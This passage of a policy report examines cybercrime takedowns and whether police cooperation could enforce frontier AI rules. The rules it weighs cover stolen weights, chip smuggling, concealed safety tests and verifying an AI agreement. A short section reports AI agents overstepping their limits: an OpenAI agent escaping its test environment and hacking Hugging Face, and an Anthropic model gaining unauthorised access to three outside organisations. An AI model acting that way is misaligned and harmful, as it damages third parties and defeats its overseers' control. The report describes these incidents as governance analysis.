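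In May 2025 someone hacked LockBit and published records of its business since the previous December. Gray, Manatova and colleagues found in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* that only 18 victims had paid, for a total of about $2.5 million, 86 per cent of which came from one payment. They report that the share of victims who paid had dropped from 54 per cent before Operation Cronos to 11.5 per cent.

The 54 per cent appears to be the share of LockBit affiliates who were paid, not the share of victims who paid. Figures that Britain's National Crime Agency released in 2024 imply that 148 affiliates had built attacks and 80 of them had been paid at least once. Gray and colleagues treat these as 148 attacks and 80 paying victims, although by their own count LockBit had named 1,876 victims on its website. A fairer comparison from the same study is the share of affiliates who were paid among those who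 built attacks, which fell from 54 per cent before Cronos to 19 per cent (10 of 54) afterwards. This may still overstate the fall, because the leaked records cover little more than four months, so affiliates had less time to get paid.

LockBit clearly suffered, but other attackers could have targeted its victims instead. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, recommends judging the effect on one group separately from the effect on all ransomware. Cronos looks less impressive on the second test. Ransomware slowed after LockBit's fall, but gangs later named 61 per cent more victims in December and January than a year before, according to data from the security firm Secureworks reported by Computer Weekly.

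Payments are a better measure of what gangs earn. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis totals of $892 million for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025. But Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it as it identified more payments, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. Payments probably changed little, then, although gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks. Only 28 per cent of victims paid, a record low. Chainalysis gives some credit to police for breaking up large gangs, but also to companies for recovering better from attacks and to regulators for pressing victims not to pay.

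### After Archetyp

In June 2025 police in five European countries, supported by Europol and Eurojust, closed Archetyp, a dark web drug market with more than 600,000 users. They arrested its alleged administrator in Barcelona and seized assets worth €7.8 million. The market had handled at least €250 million in sales since 2020.

Two rivals, Abacus and MGM Grand, shut down soon afterwards. Europol suggests that their administrators feared being targeted next and may have kept their customers' money. A new market, BlackOps, opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November, an increase of 53 per cent.

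Europol takes this as evidence that users move when popular markets close. It does show that sellers still had a large market after Archetyp closed. But BlackOps opened with more than twice as many listings as Archetyp's 17,000, so they can't all have come from Archetyp. BlackOps's sellers may have come from Abacus or MGM Grand, or may already have been selling in several places.

A listing is also only an offer to sell, and the same seller can post one product many times. The people running a new market have an obvious reason to make it look busy. The figures don't show how many drugs people bought, whether prices rose or how many sellers gave up. To measure displacement (crime moving elsewhere instead of stopping), researchers would have to follow individual sellers and count sales across all the main markets.

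David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni studied the effects of Operation Onymous, which closed several dark web markets in November 2014. They found that its impact was limited in time and scope. Many dealers retired, but prices did not rise, which suggests that buyers could still find enough drugs.

Scam centres are harder to study because their victims live in many countries and often don't know which centre defrauded them. A raid may therefore not visibly change any country's statistics. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's warning that gangs were moving is evidence of displacement, but it doesn't show how much fraud they committed afterwards. Singapore's lower scam losses in 2025 could reflect raids abroad, better bank checks or more cautious customers.

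### Is a temporary effect worth having?

An operation can do a lot of good even if the criminal market later recovers. From July 2022, the FBI had secret access to the servers of Hive, a ransomware group, and gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack. It estimated that this saved them $130 million in ransom demands. Not all of them would have paid, but those who got their files back benefited regardless of what Hive's members did next. Victims also benefit when police stop a bank transfer to a scammer or get a trafficked worker out of a scam centre.

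Takedowns also make crime more difficult and less reliable. Of the 48 booters taken down in December 2022, 23 never came back, and those that did had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than the original sites. Some former operators looked for freelance programming work. Meurs and colleagues cite a study of 220 dark web sellers who moved after a takedown, which found that most started again under new identities and lost the reputations they had built.

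Police can exploit this dependence on trust. In 2017 Dutch police secretly ran Hansa, a dark web market, while users arrived from a rival market that police had just closed. This gave them information about buyers and sellers, and made customers wonder whether police were running the next market too. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters for a similar reason and warned people who registered. Such methods need limits, because police who run an illegal service may encourage crimes that would not have happened otherwise.

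Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small operations rather than occasional large ones. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that police should aim to ensure "the market never feels stable again". This makes sense, but the evidence is mixed. The booter seizures in May 2023 came only five months after the first round and had no measurable effect on attacks. Police may need to carry out more takedowns, or different ones.

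Warnings may sometimes be better value. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets continued to rise, though the effect faded soon after the adverts ended. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Adverts probably work best on teenagers who don't realise they are breaking the law, and are unlikely to deter professional fraudsters.

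### Could AI speed up recovery?

AI will probably help criminals rebuild software and websites faster, but this may not matter much when rebuilding is already quick. Most booters that returned after the December 2022 seizures did so within days. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two weeks before the seizures, so it probably had little to do with how fast they returned. The booters couldn't quickly replace their customers, and a chatbot can't easily restore people's confidence that police aren't watching.

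AI could matter more for malware that takes months to write, or for scam centres that can replace arrested workers with chatbots.

The market for stolen access to companies' computers provides some indirect evidence. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to Darkweb IQ, a security firm cited by The Record. Chainalysis links the growing supply to AI and to passwords collected by infostealer malware. Cheaper access would help a disrupted gang start again, but Darkweb IQ says much of the access for sale is of limited use, and the figures don't separate AI's contribution from that of stolen passwords.

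None of the takedown studies described here compares how services recover with and without AI. Police could help by recording how long each seized service takes to return, how many customers it regains and whether its operators used AI to rebuild it. Dutch police already watch for new servers running the infostealer StealC, so they may have some of this data.

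## Could this system enforce rules on frontier AI?

Police cooperation could help enforce some rules on frontier AI, mainly where breaking the rule is also an ordinary crime such as theft or smuggling. It would help much less against a company that hides a failed safety test, and hardly at all against a training run that the local government tolerates. The evidence on chip smuggling is direct, because American prosecutors have brought several cases. Most claims about the other breaches are inferred from how police handle fraud and hacking.

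### The rules and their enforcers

| Rules | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
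| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US export controls | Get a licence before exporting certain technology | Commerce Department, and federal prosecutors for deliberate breaches | 20 years in prison |

Only the export controls can send anyone to prison. Regulators and civil lawyers enforce the rest, so INTERPOL and Europol have no obvious role.

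The EU's powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps the AI Office can take. It can demand documents, then test a model either directly or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. Finally, it can require changes or order the company to withdraw the model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

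The European Commission calls informal technical discussions its "first tool of choice", but it has also begun to use its formal powers over general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. Christoph considers the Commission's AI Office badly short of staff, and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people should be supervising these models by 2030.

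American export controls can work much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The department needed neither a prosecution nor another country's help, because the company was American. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the government's formal framework for early access to models is voluntary.

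### Who acted when AI agents broke out

Incidents in the summer of 2026 gave an early indication of who responds when something goes wrong at a frontier developer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The visible response came from regulators and state lawyers:

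- By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
- Fifteen American state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, as Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports.
- Alabama's attorney general demanded information under a consumer protection law (Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).
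- The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

Nobody appears to have announced criminal charges. The FBI may have been investigating quietly, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intention.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reply that some duties start earlier. For example, a company must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. If the exemption applies, the EU has little power over a model before release, when its developer knows least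 about what it can do.

### Proposals for stronger rules

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason, the bill would outlaw both AI that far surpasses humans and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

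That month Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. Mills reports that their bill includes civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A company that left one violation uncorrected for a year could owe about $91 million, a small sum for the largest developers.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. That would be very quick, given that only three countries had ratified the UN cybercrime convention more than a year after it opened for signature.

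### Four possible breaches

| Breach | Who would probably notice | Is it a crime in both countries? | Who could compel compliance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal a model's weights | The developer | Usually | Police where the thief is, though they may not recover every copy | Inference from hacking and trade secret cases |
| Smugglers export chips | Suppliers, customs or export officials | Often, if they used false papers | The exporting country, through arrests and control of supply | Observed in US prosecutions |
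| A company hides a failed safety test | An employee or outside tester | Probably not | A regulator that controls access to a market | Inference, with a parallel in the car industry |
| A tolerated training run breaks a ban | Intelligence agencies or inspectors | No | Other governments, through sanctions or supply restrictions | Inference; no such ban is in force |

#### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

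Police would probably depend on the developer to tell them that a model's weights had been stolen. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, to the AI Office within five days. California's law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore tell the AI Office before any police force hears of the theft, and police would lose the hours when they had the best chance of finding the thief.

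Existing police channels would suit the rest of the investigation fairly well. The company has its own access logs, and a contact point abroad could arrange to preserve the server that received the files. Dual criminality should hold if the thief broke into a computer. It is less certain if an employee copied files he was allowed to use, because the case would then depend on trade secret laws, which vary more between countries.

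The closest case so far to a conviction for stealing an AI model's weights is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 an American jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies. Ding lived in California, so American police could arrest him there. They would probably never be able to arrest a thief working for a foreign intelligence service.

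Recovering stolen weights would be much harder than catching the thief. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in little more than two hours. A bank can freeze stolen money because the money can be in only one account at a time, but police who seize a server with stolen weights cannot know whether another copy exists. They can still stop someone from selling the weights openly, and they can threaten customers who use them.

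#### Smuggled chips

The United States requires licences to export many advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the alleged scheme began around October 2023.

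In October 2026 one of the three, a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea does not prove that the other two are guilty.

Prosecutors have described similar methods in other cases. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) covers a chief executive accused of using false paperwork to send $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes alleged routes that involved seemingly legitimate companies, stops in South-East Asia and relabelled goods.

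These chip cases are easier for police to investigate than most breaches of frontier AI rules would be. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and trading them leaves invoices, shipping records and bank transfers. Much of this evidence is in the United States, and so were some of the suspects. American prosecutors can request records from Singapore or Malaysia through mutual legal assistance.

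Dual criminality is less straightforward. Sending an American chip to China without an American licence may be legal in the country it passes through, but lying to a supplier about the buyer is often a crime there. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging they had misled server suppliers about the equipment's final destination. American and Singaporean prosecutors could work on related conduct even though only the United States had the export rule.

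The prosecutions do not show that export controls are working well. In the Super Micro case, charges came nearly two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began, and arrests in the United States do not recover chips already running in China. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars involved in the cases with the much smaller budget of the agency that polices the exports. Nobody knows how many smugglers go uncaught, so it is impossible to tell from the number of cases whether smuggling is falling.

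Companies may also get around the rules without smuggling chips into China. A CBS investigation found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had acquired advanced chips and that some had leased or sold them to other companies in South-East Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)). A customer can use leased chips over the internet from anywhere, so a rule about where the hardware goes may not determine who benefits from it. The Commerce Department has since said it will require licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, with an exception for US-headquartered companies, according to EconoTimes.

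#### A hidden safety test

Suppose a developer in California tests a new model and finds that it gives dangerous help to people planning attacks. The executives leave this result out of their reports and release the model in Europe.

An employee is most likely to reveal a concealed test failure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel that the AI Office has set up for whistleblowers. The AI Office can also test the model, but it might not repeat the test that the model failed.

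If the AI Office asks for the company's test records, it has to rely on the company to hand over all of them. It cannot send officers to search an office in California, and the AI Act does not let it make surprise inspections of these developers even in Europe. California's attorney general could investigate under state law, but nothing obliges him to act on a request from the AI Office.

Police channels would probably be unavailable as well. Leaving out a test result breaches the AI Act and perhaps California's law, but neither makes it a crime, so police could not base a request for criminal evidence on it. Prosecutors might still be able to charge the company with fraud if it deceived investors or customers about the model's safety.

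Volkswagen's diesel scandal is a useful parallel. The company fitted cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers working with West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found much higher emissions. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

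Individuals were harder to reach. American agents arrested one German manager, Oliver Schmidt, at the end of a holiday in Florida, and he received a seven-year sentence. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, also faced American charges, but he stayed in Germany, which would not extradite him. German courts later convicted several other managers.

Outsiders caught Volkswagen because anyone could rent a car and test it. Researchers can test a released AI model in much the same way. They cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, so regulators would depend much more on staff coming forward about those models.

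The AI Office's strongest power is its control of the European market. It can order a company to withdraw the model without finding or arresting the executives. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. He gives a lower limit of 1 per cent for companies that withhold information, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3 per cent limit to them too. With a lower limit, a company could save money by hiding evidence.

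#### A tolerated training run

For the last case, suppose many countries agree to ban training runs above a certain size. A company then starts a run above that size in country G, which has not joined the agreement and welcomes the investment.

Other governments might notice a large new data centre on satellite images, unusual demand for electricity, or orders for many thousands of chips. None of this proves that the company is training a banned model, since a data centre that serves ordinary customers looks much the same from outside. The logs that would show whether the company is training one are in G.

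Cooperation between police would fail at almost every stage. The company has committed no crime in G, so G would have no reason to search its offices or surrender its staff. An INTERPOL notice might lead to an engineer's arrest abroad if her own country had made the work a crime, but her colleagues could finish the training run. G would be a safe haven for the company, which would be much more valuable to G's government than a hacker would be.

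Other governments could stop supplying chips, impose sanctions or offer G something in return for stopping. These are decisions for foreign ministries, and they may come too late if the run takes only a few months.

### Are police networks a good base?

The best argument for building on police networks is that contact points, joint investigation teams and the Budapest Convention's procedures for electronic evidence are already in place. If two members of that convention made it a crime to conceal a dangerous test result, they could use those procedures immediately. For the UN convention to help in the same way once it is in force, legislators would need to give the crime a long enough maximum sentence.

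There are also far fewer frontier developers than fraudsters. A police force that receives a million complaints must ignore most of them, but an agency could assign a team to each of a dozen companies.

All this is inference. The small number of companies also makes enforcement harder. Each has excellent lawyers, and governments increasingly depend on its products. A government may regard its leading developer as a strategic asset and protect it from foreign investigators. Police rarely face this problem in fraud cases, although powerful people protect some hackers.

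Police would also need experts to judge whether a company misrepresented a safety test, and many of the people who know how such tests work are employed by the developers. A police force could borrow specialists from a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but few countries have one.

The most serious objection is that police mostly act after a crime, and even successful takedowns have tended to reduce attacks for weeks rather than years. A temporary reduction is worthwhile when the harm comes from many separate attacks, but if a single model could help someone cause a catastrophe, preventing nine out of ten dangerous releases might not be enough.

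Police networks therefore seem useful for investigating the theft of model weights and the smuggling of chips, but poorly suited to enforcing the rules as a whole. Most enforcement has to happen before anything goes wrong, and it needs agencies with a right to inspect companies that nobody yet suspects.

### Other ways to enforce rules

| Regime | How it finds breaches | Main source of pressure | Weakness if applied to frontier AI |
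|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Surprise inspections and confessions | Fines based on turnover | Cases often take years |
| Financial supervision | Routine access to a bank's records and staff | The licence to operate | Needs many expert supervisors |
| Export control | Licence applications, shipping records and checks on buyers | Control of supply, and prison | Cannot recall chips or copied weights |
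| Nuclear inspection | Measurements, cameras, sampling and satellite images | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions | No agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is |

Competition authorities have dealt with large companies in many countries for decades. The European Commission can search a company's offices without warning and fine it up to 10 per cent of its turnover. It also waives the fine for the first cartel member to confess, which saved the truck maker MAN about €1.2 billion in 2016. But a company that hides a test by itself has no accomplice who might confess first. The American securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, may be a better model there.

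Financial supervisors examine large banks continuously, without waiting for a complaint, and can limit what a bank does before it has broken any law. Similar supervision of frontier AI developers would address the problem of timing better than police can, if regulators could hire enough people who understood what they were examining.

Finance also offers an example of how to put pressure on governments. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks become more cautious about customers in listed countries, and many governments change their laws to get off the list. Similar pressure might work on country G if it wanted foreign investment. It has not worked on North Korea, which has been on the list of highest-risk countries for years.

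The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, is the usual comparison for an AI treaty. Its inspectors keep accounts of declared nuclear material and check those accounts with cameras and environmental samples. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that independent experts can check such measurements against objective standards. AI has no comparable measurement, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal workings and agree on what harm it might do.

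Nuclear inspectors also need the state's permission. In 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The IAEA had detected a problem early, which gave other governments years to respond, but it could not make North Korea comply.

### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

Several papers published in 2026 examine how inspectors might verify compliance with an international agreement on AI, but nobody has yet tried these methods on a real agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred policies.

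Most proposals concentrate on chips, because inspectors can count them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses several methods:

- Inspectors visit a data centre and check which chips are there.
- They inspect it remotely by video, which is less intrusive once the equipment is in place.
- They compare the buyer's stated use of the chips with its line of business. A furniture company with 10,000 advanced chips would need to explain itself.
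- They audit how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer.

The paper suggests using these methods for American export controls now and learning from the results before relying on them in a treaty. That seems sensible because smugglers already have strong reasons to deceive inspectors, so export controls would be a much more realistic test than an exercise among cooperative companies. The relabelled goods in the American cases suggest that a quick look at a row of servers won't be enough.

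*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready to use. But they need many staff and cannot monitor a site continuously, so a company could train a banned model between visits unless inspectors left something behind to record what the chips were doing. The paper cites an assessment that the strictest audits, designed to catch a company actively deceiving its inspectors, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

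Restrictions on research would be harder to check than restrictions on hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments might do it, mainly inside countries that have joined an agreement. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the most capable systems, so inspectors could monitor the hardware and interview the experts. The paper also predicts that AI will take over more of the research. That would make interviews less useful, because a secret project would need fewer people who might talk.

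*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes increasing scrutiny in stages, partly modelled on the IAEA. Inspectors would look more closely if a company's chips showed unusual activity, if it missed a scheduled report or if a credible outsider accused it. A first breach would lead to compulsory corrections and more monitoring. This would treat honest mistakes fairly, but a company might accept the extra monitoring if it could finish one banned training run. For the most dangerous breaches, inspectors would need the power to halt the work while they investigated.

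All these methods work best in countries that have agreed to them. In country G's case, they could show where the chips went and give other governments earlier warning, but inspectors would still not be let in.

### How ready are countries to enforce across borders?

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. It is a project of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Two Chinese academics and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and its contributors include AI developers such as Alibaba and Baidu.

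One of its 22 indicators covers cross-border enforcement. The researchers looked for public evidence of six things:

1. The national accreditation body has joined an international arrangement for recognising certificates.
2. A regulator has agreed to cooperate with another country on AI.
3. Somebody accepts complaints about AI disputes that cross borders.
4. Since 2024, authorities have carried out a joint investigation or otherwise helped or shared information with another country on AI.
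5. Since 2024, a court or regulator has issued a decision about a foreign AI provider.
6. The country reviews foreign AI services for compliance or controls their access to its market.

A country needs all six for the top tier, S. For the next tier, A, it needs the fourth and fifth, plus either the third or the sixth. A country with only the fourth or the fifth reaches tier B.

Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries, or seven at most, reached the top two tiers. The proportion was also below 30 per cent for sharing information about AI risks and holding joint exercises, and only about a quarter of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents. About two-thirds did well on setting and updating technical standards. The World Internet Conference does not combine its results into overall country scores or rankings.

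The low figure for cross-border enforcement may still overstate countries' ability to enforce rules on frontier AI. Decisions by data protection, consumer and competition authorities all count, so a country could reach tier A by working with a neighbour to investigate how a foreign chatbot uses personal data. It would not have to show that it could obtain a hidden safety test from a company abroad, let alone stop a training run. But the figure could also be too low, because it is based only on public information, and police and intelligence agencies often keep their cooperation secret.

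Which countries are included also matters, because a company that wants to break the rules needs to find only one that isn't ready. The 24 include the United States, China, Britain and Singapore, but not Malaysia, through which American prosecutors say smugglers sent AI servers.
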